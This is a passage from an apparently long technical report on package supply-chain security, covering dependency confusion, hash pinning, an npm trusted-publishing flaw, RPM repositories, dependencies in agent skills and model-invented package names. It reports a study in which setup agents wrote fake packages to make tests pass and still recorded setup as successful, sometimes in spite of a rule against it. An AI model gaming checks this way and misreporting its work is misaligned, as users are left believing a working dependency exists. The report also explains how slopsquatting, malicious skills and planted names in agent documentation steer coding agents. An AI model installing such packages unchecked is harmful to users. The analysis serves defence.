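In April 2026 Paul Moore, who had the final decision, proposed giving up. By then nobody had finished the pip version and Moore knew of no second index that had adopted the proposal. Moore's *Proposal* (2026) argued that PEP 708 was now doing harm, because "why not just implement PEP 708" had become a reasonable objection to any other fix. A PyPI administrator replied with a count of how projects had used the new field:

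| What the entry pointed to | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| The project's own source code | 813 |
| PyPI itself | 34 |
| Unknown | 16 |
| Another index | 13 |
| Documentation | 4 |

Only 13 of the 880 entries did what the proposal intended, and one user had made seven of those. Most of the other six were broken links.

One participant objected that index priority does not replace PEP 708, because each user has to configure it, whereas PEP 708 could have protected people who configured nothing. Another suggested adding PEP 708 support to Nvidia's index to break the deadlock, since the maintainers of installers and indexes were waiting for each other to act. Moore agreed that the problem was social and not technical, but rejected PEP 708 because he did not want a security standard that gained attention only under threat of removal.

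### Hash checking and lockfiles

pip checks hashes before it chooses a version. If the company has recorded the hash of its own `glyph-set` 1.4, pip discards the stranger's files at step 2, whatever their name, version or index. Hash checking is the strongest of these defences for installations repeated many times.

Hash pinning does not protect the first resolution. A resolver must run to produce the list of hashes, and if it combines the public and private indexes and picks the attacker's package, the list will contain the hash of the malicious file. The same can happen whenever a dependency is updated, because the resolver has to choose again.

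A lockfile records the exact version, source and hash of every dependency that a resolver chose. Python had no standard lockfile format until 2025, and for about a year uv was the only tool that could install from that format. pip 26.1 added experimental support in spring 2026, though the pip team's *Announcement* (2026) warns that the feature may change or disappear. InfoQ (2026) reports that Willison used the feature to lock two programs and all their dependencies in a 519-line file. Few people will read a file that long, so the hashes mostly protect against later changes, not against an entry that was already bad when the file was created.

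pip can also ignore packages uploaded in the last few days, and in version 26.1 the user can give this delay as a number of days. A four-day delay would have protected most people from `torchtriton`, though perhaps not those who installed the nightly build just before PyTorch found out. The delay depends on indexes publishing upload times, and according to a participant in the PEP 708 debate PyTorch's own index did not do so in April 2026.

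### Trusted publishing and recycled repository names

npm introduced trusted publishing in July 2025 so that maintainers would no longer have to store long-lived passwords for uploading packages. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains that a maintainer registers the code repository and the automated workflow that may publish a package. GitHub, which owns npm, then issues a signed token each time the workflow runs, and npm exchanges it for a credential that expires within minutes.

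In October 2026 the security firm Bloom Security disclosed that npm had identified the repository by its name, in the form owner/repository. GitHub also includes each repository's permanent number in the token, but npm did not check it. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, another person could register the old name and gain the right to publish the package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. Bloom tested the attack only on its own package and repositories, and its researcher Golan Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had used the attack.

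The flaw applied only to repositories that had not yet published a version of the package, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). The first successful release attached the permission to the permanent number. The flaw therefore exposed only packages whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but not used it, or had changed repositories in between.

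Users requested the right package from the right registry, so this was not dependency confusion, but the missing check is similar. pip treats packages with the same name on two indexes as the same project, and npm treated a repository name as belonging to the same owner at two different times. npm also attaches a signed record of where each package was built. In such an attack, the record would have been valid and listed the attacker's repository, so only a user who knew the right repository could have noticed.

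Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026 and GitHub confirmed it three days later. The fix came on 2 October. A new configuration now expires unless a release succeeds within 48 hours, which greatly shortens the period in which the name can change owners. Zorz notes that GitHub has not said whether it retroactively attached older configurations to a permanent number.

GitHub (2026) had already announced in April that the identity its tokens present to cloud services would include permanent numbers, because a new owner of an old name could otherwise gain access to the previous owner's resources. PyPI's trusted publishing protects against recreated GitHub accounts, but PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that it lacks this protection for GitLab, where PyPI still accepts a new user or group that has taken over a deleted one's name.

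Bloom argues that AI agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install packages without anyone looking at each one. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting transitive dependencies. Bloom is a security vendor, and its figures come from a few dozen organisations. Bloom also reports blocking a customer's agent as it tried to install one of the exposed packages, but doesn't claim that the package was malicious.

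### Why RPM distributions are less exposed

RPM users' main protection against strangers' packages is that strangers have difficulty getting them into the repositories. DNF's resolver does not provide this protection, because it uses the same highest-version rule as pip. On a newly installed Fedora machine, the software repositories belong mainly to the distribution. Another packager normally has to review a new package before it enters Fedora, and Red Hat decides what enters Red Hat Enterprise Linux. An outsider who notices an unused name cannot register it in these repositories, as somebody did with `torchtriton` on PyPI.

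When package signature checks are on, an outsider also needs a signing key that the machine accepts. npm has no equivalent author signature. According to InfoQ's (2026) report on npm's 2026 security changes, developers keep asking for one, but npm has declined for a decade on the grounds that it would deter contributors. The same report describes trusted publishing as optional and unevenly adopted. Distributions avoid this problem by signing centrally on behalf of a limited number of packagers.

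These reasons are about how distributions work. Birsan's research did not cover yum or DNF, so it has no comparable measurement of how exposed companies with private RPM repositories were.

Third-party repositories weaken both protections. Anyone with a Fedora account can publish packages on Copr, and a user who enables a repository there normally accepts its key as well. At default settings, the package manager then considers that repository as a source for every package on the machine, like the second repository in the libx example. A package called `font-extras` can even satisfy a requirement for `glyph-set` by declaring that it provides that name. pip matches only the project's own name, so RPM is more permissive than pip once an untrustworthy repository is enabled.

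Even so, an attacker has a harder task than on PyPI, where all publishers share one index. Each Copr repository belongs to a particular person or group, and enabling one does not enable the others. The attacker therefore has to persuade someone to enable a repository or take over one already in use.

Confusion can also happen by accident. Suppose the company packages its private `glyph-set` 1.4 as an RPM, and a Fedora packager later adds an unrelated program with the same name at version 3.0. If the two repositories have equal priority, the company's machines would replace the private package with Fedora's at the next update, and `invoice-maker` would stop working. Fedora's postponed vendor rule would prevent that replacement if the two packages had different vendor tags, but it would not stop a new machine from installing the wrong package.

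These protections do not apply to software that users install by other means. A Fedora user who installed the PyTorch nightly build with pip in the last days of 2022 would have received the malicious `torchtriton` like anyone else on Linux, because DNF was not involved.

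## Undeclared and circular dependencies in 1.43 million agent skills

Skills have no standard place to list their dependencies, so readers have to infer them from plain-language instructions, example commands and scripts. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia et al., July 2026) does this for more than a million skills.

The skills came from SkillsMP, a marketplace that indexes public skill files on GitHub. On 6 June 2026 it listed 1,640,440 skills, of which the researchers could download 1,434,046. Most companies' internal skills are not on public GitHub, so the study doesn't cover them. The proportions may also become outdated quickly. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) describes a SkillsMP snapshot with over 2 million listings, after fourfold growth in six months.

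### Finding dependencies in prose

The researchers' program, SkillDepAnalyzer, looks for three kinds of dependency: other skills, packages from registries such as npm and PyPI, and outside services such as MCP servers. Separate scanners search a skill's metadata, instructions and code for signs of each kind. The program then uses the context of each match to discard examples, templates and words that only look like package names. It keeps doubtful matches as notes but does not count them.

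Suppose a skill called `invoice-check` tells the agent to install `glyph-set` and then follow the `page-layout` skill. The program should record `glyph-set` as a package and `page-layout` as a skill. If the text also mentions `report-kit` as an example of a naming style, the program should ignore it. The program then searches `page-layout` the same way, building the graph one layer at a time.

To test the program, two researchers labelled the dependencies in 500 skills by hand, after settling their rules on 50 others. Working separately, they found 1,583 and 1,590 dependencies and agreed on 1,581. They discussed the other 11 and kept five. Of the dependencies the program reported, 92% were on the final list (a precision of 0.92), and it found 98% of those on the list (a recall of 0.98). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.95.

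DeepSeek-v4-pro, a general language model that the researchers gave the same task, scored 0.52, partly because it reported related items that the skill didn't need. Conventional tools for listing a program's components cannot detect skills or services. The best of them scored 0.58 on packages alone. The researchers also checked 100 complete graphs, and their program again scored 0.95, although none of these graphs was more than five layers deep.

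These are good scores, but every other figure in the study also depends on SkillDepAnalyzer, so a systematic error would affect all of them. The researchers picked the 500 skills to cover every kind of dependency, and these skills average about three dependencies each. Most skills in the full collection have none, which leaves more room for false matches than the test did. The people who labelled the sample also used the program's definition of a dependency, which can be looser than an RPM packager's. A high score therefore shows that the program finds dependencies in that sense.

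Simpler methods miss more dependencies. *Skillware* (2026) searched 138,133 SKILL.md files for written paths to supporting files and found at least one in 23.2%. The paper warns that this search misses implicit dependencies, command names and remote services, and can count paths that are outdated or only illustrative.

### Few skills declare what they need

Almost every skill in the collection has a name and a description, but only 20.12% give a version and 11.25% a licence. Just 1.40% have a field that could declare dependencies, such as `dependencies` or `requires`, although SkillDepAnalyzer found dependencies in 36.60%:

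| Direct dependency on | Skills | Share of the collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another skill | 127,891 | 8.92% |
| A package | 221,925 | 15.48% |
| An outside service | 319,013 | 22.25% |
| At least one of these | 524,802 | 36.60% |
| All three | 11,041 | 0.77% |

Authors have little reason to add such a field. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code ignores a field it doesn't recognise and reports no error. Uploading a skill with such a field to claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, fails with an error that lists the field. The Agent Skills format has an optional `metadata` field for an author's own notes, but Claude Code doesn't act on its contents.

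Skill authors can declare dependencies by packaging their skills as a Claude Code plugin. Anthropic's *Constrain plugin dependency versions* explains that if two plugins require different version ranges of a third, Claude Code installs the highest version that satisfies both. If the ranges don't overlap, it leaves the first plugin unchanged and does not install the second. Claude Code has no version ranges to compare for skills outside a plugin.

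DNF does not install `invoice-maker` if nothing provides `mail-service`. Claude Code loads a skill regardless of what its text refers to, so a missing dependency shows up only when the agent tries to use it.

### Different skills under the same name

Even a declared dependency on a skill would be hard to resolve by name, because 58.73% of the skills share their name with another record. The researchers used the folder name for skills without a name in the metadata. Of the shared names, 88.76% occur in more than one repository, and 99.31% belong to files with different content.

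The researchers interpret this as different skills with the same name. Some are probably edited copies, which also count as different content. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* notes that people mostly reuse skills by copying and modifying the SKILL.md file, and that marketplaces do not track the copies.

But copying doesn't explain all the collisions. *Packaged, But Not Portable* (2026) found 94,837 distinct skill names in agent plugins. The 28% of names that more than one plugin used accounted for 78% of individual skills. `code-reviewer` came from 300 different repository owners, the most of any name, and `systematic-debugging` came from 221. The paper counted repeats within one organisation separately and attributes the rest to many people choosing the obvious name for a common job.

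On an RPM system, two packages named `libx` are normally versions of the same library, and the solver keeps only one. Two skills named `code-reviewer` may share only a purpose, and which one runs depends on the agent program. In Claude Code, a skill installed company-wide overrides a user's personal one, and a personal skill overrides one in the project folder. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* gives the universal convention as a project's skill overriding the user's. It recommends logging a warning to tell the user about the override.

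Claude Code avoids this problem for skills in plugins by prefixing their names with the plugin's name, much as npm does with scopes. It also reserves the prefix `anthropic-skills` for skills that it downloads from the user's claude.ai account. However, *Packaged, But Not Portable* found that version 1.0.0 of the Agent Plugins standard, which is meant to work across agent programs, has no rule for which of two skills with the same name should run.

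Skills with different names can also displace each other, because the model chooses between them by reading their descriptions. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) tested pairs of similar skills in coding agents. On 193 pairs, installing the second skill reduced use of the first by 20.1 percentage points in Claude Code and 18.2 in OpenAI's Codex. Each combination of model, settings and pair ran only once, and agents vary from run to run, but the similar results on two platforms make chance an unlikely explanation. In the collection that Jia and colleagues studied, 25.88% of skills share their description with another skill, ignoring minor differences in form.

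### A skill with no packages and a skill with 1,754

A skill that refers to other skills also acquires their dependencies. The researchers measure this with an amplification factor, the number of transitive dependencies divided by the number of direct ones. The median is 0.5, so a typical skill brings in few dependencies that its own text doesn't mention. For one skill in a hundred, the factor is 130.5 or more.

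The researchers' main example is `windows-95-web-designer`, a skill for building websites that look like the 1995 operating system. It names no packages and refers to three other skills. SkillDepAnalyzer followed those references recursively and found 1,938 components, including 1,754 packages. The researchers attribute such cases to skills that coordinate a workflow and delegate parts of it to other skills.

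The skill's own text suggests a weaker connection. The copy on the skills.sh marketplace, *Windows 95 Web Designer*, names three other skills under the heading "Do NOT use for". It recommends `windows-3-1-web-designer` for the look of Windows 3.1, and the other two for neon-coloured retro designs and Apple's style. If these are the three references that the program counted, the skill works without any of them, and an RPM packager would not list them as requirements.

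The 1,754 packages are therefore best understood as the most that an agent could reach by following every reference. No installer would put them all on a user's machine. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *windows-95-web-designer* (2026), an automatic security audit of this skill alone, rated it safe and detected no external dependencies. That finding doesn't conflict with the package count, because the audit covered only the files in the skill's folder.

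The npm package `rimraf`, which deletes folders, is a direct dependency of 1,495 skills, and another 5,160 get it only through skills they refer to. In the graph, 71.87% of links between skills and npm packages are inherited this way, as are 73.33% of links to PyPI packages. Among skills with dependencies, 22.42% get packages only through other skills, so someone reading their own files would find none.

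Dependencies also concentrate on a few popular targets. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration, from 0 if every target has equally many dependents to 1 if a single target has them all. It is 0.925 for skills and 0.944 for packages, compared with 0.87 for npm, which was already known for its concentrated dependencies. The 20 most used skills receive 14.12% of all references between skills, so a harmful change to one of them could spread widely.

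### Cycles in text that an agent loads

According to the study, 30.41% of skills with dependencies reach a cycle. This cannot be a share of all 524,802 skills with some kind of dependency, because that would be about 160,000 skills and only 127,891 refer to another skill. If the share applies to those 127,891, about 39,000 skills reach a cycle, or 2.7% of the collection. The 22.42% with hidden packages may also be a share of this smaller group.

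Some cycles are just cross-references. In Open Skill Index's copy (*Some_claude_skills windows-3-1-web-designer*), `windows-3-1-web-designer` refers readers who want the Windows 95 look to `windows-95-web-designer`, which refers those who want the older look back to it. Other cycles connect parts of one job. A skill for Microsoft's Defender security product leaves the design of detection rules to a more general skill, which links to two others that link back to it. The largest group the researchers describe has 140 skills about keeping Bitcoin safe.

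Circular dependencies among RPM packages cause failures when a scriptlet runs before the packages it needs are installed. Loading the text of skills that depend on each other doesn't cause this problem. When a session starts, an agent program gives the model only the name and description of each installed skill. It adds a skill's full text when the model or the user invokes it, and supporting files when the instructions call for them.

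Suppose a user asks for a Windows 3.1 website and then decides on Windows 95. The agent loads the Windows 3.1 skill and follows its reference to load the Windows 95 skill. That skill refers back to the first, which is already in the conversation, so Claude Code adds a short note saying so instead of a second copy. The agent would have ended up with the same two texts if the user had started with Windows 95.

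Claude Code does add the full text again if it has changed, for example because the skill includes the output of a command and that output is different. Skills can also be lost when Claude Code summarises a long conversation to free space. It keeps the first 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) of each recently used skill, up to a total of 25,000. Only five skills of that length would fit, so an agent that had worked through much of the Bitcoin group would continue without most of the group's instructions. Agent Skills' guide for developers warns that losing a skill in this way makes the agent perform worse "without any visible error".

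Order can still matter once the agent acts on the text. A script in one skill may need a program that another skill's instructions install. An RPM packager could declare this with `Requires(post)`, but a skill's author can only describe it in prose, and the agent may discover that the order was wrong when the script fails. If two skills each needed the other's program first, they would be stuck, like two packages whose scriptlets need each other. The study's count of cycles doesn't separate such cases from cross-references.

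### Reviewing one skill at a time

Cycles make it harder to review skills individually. A reviewer who approves one skill in a group approves text that can send the agent to all the others, and a later change to any of them can affect what the agent does after it loads the approved skill. In the 140-skill group, checking one skill properly could mean checking all 140, plus the packages and services they use.

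Permissions have the same problem. In Claude Code, a skill can list tools that the agent may use without asking the user, and the approval lasts until the user's next message. If that skill leads the agent to invoke a second one before then, the second skill's list also applies, even if somebody reviewed only the first. A skill can also register hooks, which stay active for the rest of the session.

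Two things limit how far a chain of references can lead. An author can mark a skill so that Claude Code runs it only when the user asks for it by name, which prevents the agent from following a reference to it on its own. The agent also normally can't follow a reference to a skill that isn't installed. Jia and colleagues write that installing one member of a group brings in the others, but they also found that existing skill installers have no systematic way to manage dependencies. If the members are on the same machine, the more likely reason is that somebody copied a whole collection. *One Skill Too Many* advises projects that copy collections to remove the skills that duplicate ones they already have.

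### How skills reach known malicious and vulnerable items

The researchers then searched the graph for items that security firms had already reported, and for text patterns associated with attacks. For each, they counted the skills that reach it at all and those that reach it only through a dependency. The table gives a selection:

| Item or pattern | Skills that reach it | Only through a dependency |
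| --- | --- | --- |
| Skills reported as malicious | 194 | 26 (13.40%) |
| The npm package axios | 3,413 | 3,345 (98.01%) |
| The npm package Nx | 81 | 53 (65.43%) |
| MCP servers reported as malicious or vulnerable | 29 | 27 (93.10%) |
| Text resembling remote code execution | 6,097 | 3,888 (63.77%) |
| Text resembling theft of passwords or keys | 1,189 | 812 (68.29%) |

In the first row, 26 of the 194 skills that reach a reported malicious skill through their dependencies inherit a malicious label, or about 13.40%. The row is easy to misread because one sentence in the study describes that percentage as a share of skills in general. Both 26 and 194 are tiny numbers in a collection of 1.43 million.

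Axios, a widely used library for web requests, was the target of a documented supply-chain attack. Only 68 skills depend on it directly, so searching individual skill files for its name would have missed nearly all of the 3,345 indirect connections. A connection to axios does not mean that an agent installed a malicious version. A user would have been at risk if the agent had installed axios while a malicious version was available and the instructions had not pinned a safe one. The researchers found installation instructions that did not pin a version. Some of the indirect connections may also be as loose as the references in the Windows 95 skill, but the study gives no breakdown.

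The last two rows come from searching the skills' text with regular expressions. The pattern for remote code execution can match ordinary installation commands, since many legitimate skills tell the agent to download a tool and run it. The researchers call these matches audit signals, not confirmed vulnerabilities, and they inspected only key cases by hand. One was a skill for managing GitHub repositories, which matches the remote execution pattern. Of the 47 skills that depend on it, 44 do so only indirectly, through another dependency.

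The researchers also confirmed by hand that some reported items were still in circulation. Copies of two malicious skills, `clawhub1` and `clawbhub`, remained in a repository belonging to a publisher not named in the original reports, and skills that depend on that collection could reach them. Another skill still referred to `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server that a security firm had reported as malicious, and other skills in the same repository depended on that skill. The researchers notified the developers. When a marketplace deletes a malicious skill, it removes only its own entry, and it can't warn the people who copied the file because nobody records who they are.

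## Package names invented by language models

A language model writing a skill can make up a package name, leaving the skill with an install command for a package that has never existed. An agent can make the same mistake when a task needs a library and nobody has specified one.

### How a model picks a dependency

Suppose the billing company asks an agent for a script that prints barcodes on its invoices. The model predicts each piece of the script from the text before it, and it produces the package name in the install command the same way. It doesn't look the name up on PyPI unless the program running it offers a search tool and the model uses it. The most plausible name usually belongs to a real package, but sometimes nobody has published a package under that name.

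pip receives the name as if the user had typed it. In the libx example, DNF's solver started from the user's request for `app` and worked out everything else from there. Here the model's guess takes the place of the request. As long as some package has the name, the resolver can pick the best version and meet every transitive dependency without an error.

In an RPM package, by contrast, the packager writes each requirement, or rpm's tools derive it from the package's files, for a program that the packager has built. The distribution can test the requirement before users see it, because it is in the same index as the packages that should meet it. An install command that an agent writes during a task is in no index, so nobody can test it in advance.

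According to the blog post *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), developers who type an import statement are asserting that they know which package they want, but when a model generates the statement, "nobody made that assertion". Seth Larson suggested the word "slopsquatting" in a conversation with the post's author in April 2025.

Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models repeatedly generated instructions to install `huggingface-cli`, a wrong name for a real tool, and published a harmless package under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, according to *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, an entry on Willison's blog.

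### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues gave 16 models about 19,000 coding questions and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They took package names from install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which might help with the question. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's list.

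Of the packages the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The average was 21.7% for open-source models and 5.2% for commercial ones, so the overall figure mostly reflects the open models of 2024. People still cite it as a current figure for AI in general, as in the headline of Churchill (2026), *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*.

The models invented 205,474 different package names. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, reports that about 45% of these names came back every time a model received the same question again. Such names are more useful to an attacker than names a model produces only once.

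Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. In November, Churilov checked every suspicious name against the live registries twice, using two methods.

| Model | Measured in | Invented names, as a share of package mentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source models, average | 2024 | 21.7% |
| Commercial models, average | 2024 | 5.2% |
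| GPT-4 Turbo, the best of that group | 2024 | 3.59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 5.02% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open weights) | 2026 | 4.80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2026 | 4.77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 4.09% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 3.63% |

The rate at which commercial models invent package names has barely changed, and the best commercial model of 2026 does about as well as the best of 2024. Open models have improved, at least the strongest ones, since DeepSeek V3.2 now does about as well as its commercial competitors.

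The comparison is approximate. Churilov counted names only in install commands and import statements and did not ask the models for lists. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look better than they are. The study tested five models, none of which was released after March 2026 or could search the web.

Small models invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four languages and found that all of them invented names. In Python, 35.6% of the package names from a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters did not exist, compared with 12.6% for the version with 6.7 billion.

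How often a model gives suspicious package names also depends on the kind of request. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) wrote 300 requests to test a small model that programmers can run on their own machines. After one retry, the model still gave a suspicious package name for 73% of the requests in the group most likely to make it invent something, but for none of the 20 data engineering tasks.

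Agents probably invent fewer names than a model on its own does. TrendAI's *slopsquatting when ai agents hallucinate malicious packages* found that coding agents with step-by-step reasoning and web search invented names about half as often, though complex requests still produced one or two invented names at a time. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested seven models on a project that used the Python library Celery but didn't name any package in its documentation. All seven inferred the right name in every run. However, Celery is well known, and invented names are more likely for obscure tools.

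### The react-codeshift package

React is a JavaScript library for building web interfaces. Programmers update old React code with small programs called codemods, and two real npm packages help with this: `jscodeshift`, a general tool from Facebook, and `react-codemod`, a set of codemods for React. `react-codeshift` sounds like another, but nobody had published a package with that name until January 2026.

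Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, traced the name `react-codeshift` to a single change made on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 model-written skills to a public GitHub repository of agent plugins, apparently without review. At least two of the skills told agents to run `react-codeshift` with npx, npm's tool for downloading a package and running it immediately. Eriksen concludes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that the model had merged the names of two real packages.

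People then copied the skills. By the time Eriksen claimed the name, 237 repositories referred to it, none of them a major project. About 100 were forks that had kept the original file in the same place, one user had put copies in more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated the text into Japanese. The references in all 237 repositories therefore come from one mistake.

On 14 January 2026 Eriksen registered `react-codeshift` on npm and published an empty package. It had about 74 downloads that day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Unused names normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from registry mirrors and security scanners, and none afterwards. Eriksen attributes the 12 later downloads to agents that followed the skills.

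That reading is reasonable, but download counts don't show who made a request. Some of the 12 may have come from people who copied the command or from automated builds. Requests were still arriving days after the scanners had finished. If an attacker had registered the name first, each of those requests could have run the attacker's code with the user's permissions.

In the 89 days before Eriksen registered the name, a lookup on npm would have exposed the error. Nobody checked, and the skill format had no dependency field that a tool could have used to check automatically.

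Documentation written for agents has the same weakness. Many websites now publish an llms.txt file that describes their products for AI agents. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had found references to unclaimed names in such files on 120 domains. The researchers registered one, and a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). Some of these names may be outdated rather than invented, but anyone can register either kind. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a similar demonstration against popular AI assistants.

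Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust Me, Import This* that a malicious skill can also bias which packages a coding agent recommends.

### Checking existence, age and owner

Checking that a package exists before installing it does not protect an agent once an attacker has registered the invented name. On 13 January 2026 this check would have stopped an agent from running `react-codeshift`. From 14 January it would have let the agent continue, because the name then belonged to Eriksen's package. That package was harmless, but a malicious one would also have passed.

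Checking that a package exists catches an invented name only until an attacker registers it. Spracklen and colleagues make the same point about systems that compare a model's output with a list of every package on PyPI or npm, since the list includes the name once it is registered. The attacker can also write convincing documentation and set up a GitHub repository, which may mislead a developer who inspects the package.

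A model can also suggest a package that exists but is the wrong one. Asked for a tool that extracts tables from PDF files, it may suggest `tabula` instead of `tabula-py`, as Schipper (2026) shows in *Slopsquatting*. The `tabula` package on PyPI formats text tables, and its last release was in November 2012. Raj and Sahu collected 179 suspicious names from their models' answers, and half already existed on PyPI, mostly as poor lookalikes of well-known projects. Their own classifier had flagged the names as suspicious, so the proportion depends on which names it flagged.

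A checker can also reject correct code if it looks up a library's import name, because Python programs often import a library by a different name from the one used to install it. The package `opencv-python`, for example, is imported as `cv2`. Raj and Sahu traced most of their system's mistakes to such mismatches and added a table of 24 name pairs. Churilov corrected the same error. Earlier versions of that study put the five models' invention rates at 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted import names of real packages as inventions.

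Other information about a package is more useful than whether it exists. The number of maintainers a package has and whether its page links to GitHub provided 82% of the signal in Raj and Sahu's classifier. A handwritten rule using only two features did as well as the trained classifier. However, an attacker can easily add a link, and Raj and Sahu tested the rule on names that models produced, not against people trying to get past it.

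Checking a package's age helps against an attacker who has just registered the name, as pip's delay for new uploads would have helped with `torchtriton`. It does not help against one who registers the name early and waits, and it would not have excluded the old `tabula` package. Checking the owner is even harder for an invented name, because there is no rightful owner to compare with. A checker can only look for signs that other people use and maintain the package.

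Bagmar and Saraf combined several of these checks in a program of about 400 lines for Claude Code. Before a `pip install` command runs, the program reads it and checks the package's name, existence, age, source and known vulnerabilities. It blocked ten of the eleven attacks in their tests and wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. It missed a case in which a misleading error message had suggested a package that was on PyPI, because nothing about the command looked wrong.

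These results are encouraging but indirect. The researchers tested the program on the same attacks they wrote it for, and none of those attacks used a name that a model had invented. The program also reads only the install command. *YUL* (2026) notes that agents often write a dependency straight into a project's configuration file, and describes a tool that checks that file as well, though the tool is mainly meant to block outdated versions.

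### Allowlists, private indexes and human approval

An allowlist helps if someone at the company reviews each package before adding it and installers refuse everything else. Registering a name on npm doesn't add it to the list, so installing `react-codeshift` would have failed both before and after 14 January.

A private index can enforce the list on every machine that uses it, provided that it doesn't pass unknown names on to the public registry. Passing them on would also reopen the problem of same-name private packages. Spracklen and colleagues call company indexes a great practice but "only as good as the detection methods" behind them. A private index closely resembles a Linux distribution's repository and has the same drawback, which is that agents and developers have to wait for packages that nobody has reviewed yet. A team that finds the wait too long will look for ways around it.

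Spracklen and colleagues also recommend that a person verify every new package. How well this works depends on what the person checks. npx already asks for confirmation before it downloads a package, and Eriksen expects most people, like most agents, to simply agree. The prompt shows only the package's name, and invented names are plausible because models build them from familiar parts.

Churchill gives a secondhand account of a case in which approval worked. The software firm Softjourn requires its engineers to check every package an AI recommends. One engineer looked up the source of a suggested package, found a repository a few days old with almost no downloads, and did not install it. An attacker had registered the invented name and filled the package with malicious code. Because of the rule, the engineer looked at the package's history, which an ordinary confirmation prompt does not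 show.

Asking a model to review its own answer catches some errors. In the 2024 tests, ChatGPT and DeepSeek models recognised their invented names about 80% of the time. When Raj and Sahu passed the small model's failures to a larger model from the same family, about 84% of them recurred, so they suggest using a model from a different family for the check.

Reviewing packages after installation is too late to stop many attacks, because a package can run code during installation. Bagmar and Saraf had Claude Sonnet 4.6 set up a project containing a malicious package, then asked it for a quick security review. In all ten runs, it installed the package and then found it in the review.

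### When no package has the name

DNF, pip and npm all stop with an error when they cannot find a required name. They differ in who can later supply a package with that name, after which the same command succeeds.

| Source of packages | Who can supply the missing name |
| --- | --- |
| Fedora's own repositories | A Fedora packager, normally after review |
| A company's private index | Whoever the company authorises |
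| An npm scope | Accounts that the scope's owner authorises |
| PyPI, or npm without a scope | Anyone with an account, unless the registry has blocked the name |

In an open registry, a missing name therefore goes to the first person who registers it. An error can be falsely reassuring. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 avoided a misspelled Rust package only because nobody had registered it. The build failed, and the models corrected the spelling without treating it as a security problem. If someone had registered the package, there would have been no error.

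Registries block some invented names. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, and sent an earlier, longer list to PyPI's security team. The team replied that its rules left 41 of the PyPI names open to registration. On npm, four of the 104 names are in a scope that belongs to an existing organisation, so outsiders can't claim them.

Attackers have been slow to register the rest. Of 2,282 names that the five models invented, 25 (roughly 1%) had been registered about six months later. During those months Churilov accidentally published the list of shared names. They were registered at the same rate as the others, although the sample could have revealed only a large increase. At least one of the 25 packages carried malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had already found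 and removed malware, which shows that deleting a package does not stop models from recommending it.

Unlike DNF, an agent can also write the missing package itself. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tested two software setup agents on four small projects, each of which needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to get. In almost every run, the agents wrote a fake package with the right name so that the project's tests would pass. Both agents usually still recorded the setup as successful. No outsider's code enters this way, but the user believes that a working dependency is in place.

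Instructions alone did not reliably prevent agents from faking a dependency. SetupX, one of the two agents, did so in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with one. In some logs, the model quotes the rule and then describes its fake package as part of the normal setup.

Matter had more success with a simpler agent built for the purpose. The agent received a direct rule against substitutes and a tool for reporting that the setup was impossible, and using the tool ended the run. Neither of the two models tested faked anything in 16 runs, whereas both had done so in all 16 without these measures. Offering the reporting tool alone made no difference. The same combination worked in SetupX once the agent could call the tool directly instead of describing the action in text, but the other agent, Repo2Run, also needed a new prompt that emphasized passing the tests less.

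## Malicious skills, plugins and MCP servers in agent marketplaces

Registering a package name that models invent works only if they keep producing that name. Attackers can reach agents more directly by publishing a skill, plugin or MCP server in a marketplace, or by gaining control of one that people already use. Attackers did both between September 2025 and October 2026. Researchers also found a flaw in four coding agents that would have let an attacker replace plugins whose versions somebody had reviewed and pinned.

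### False prerequisites on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. Its users install third-party skills from ClawHub, a community marketplace. In early February 2026 the security firm Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Koi (2026) attributes 335 of them to what appears to be a single campaign, which the firm named ClawHavoc.

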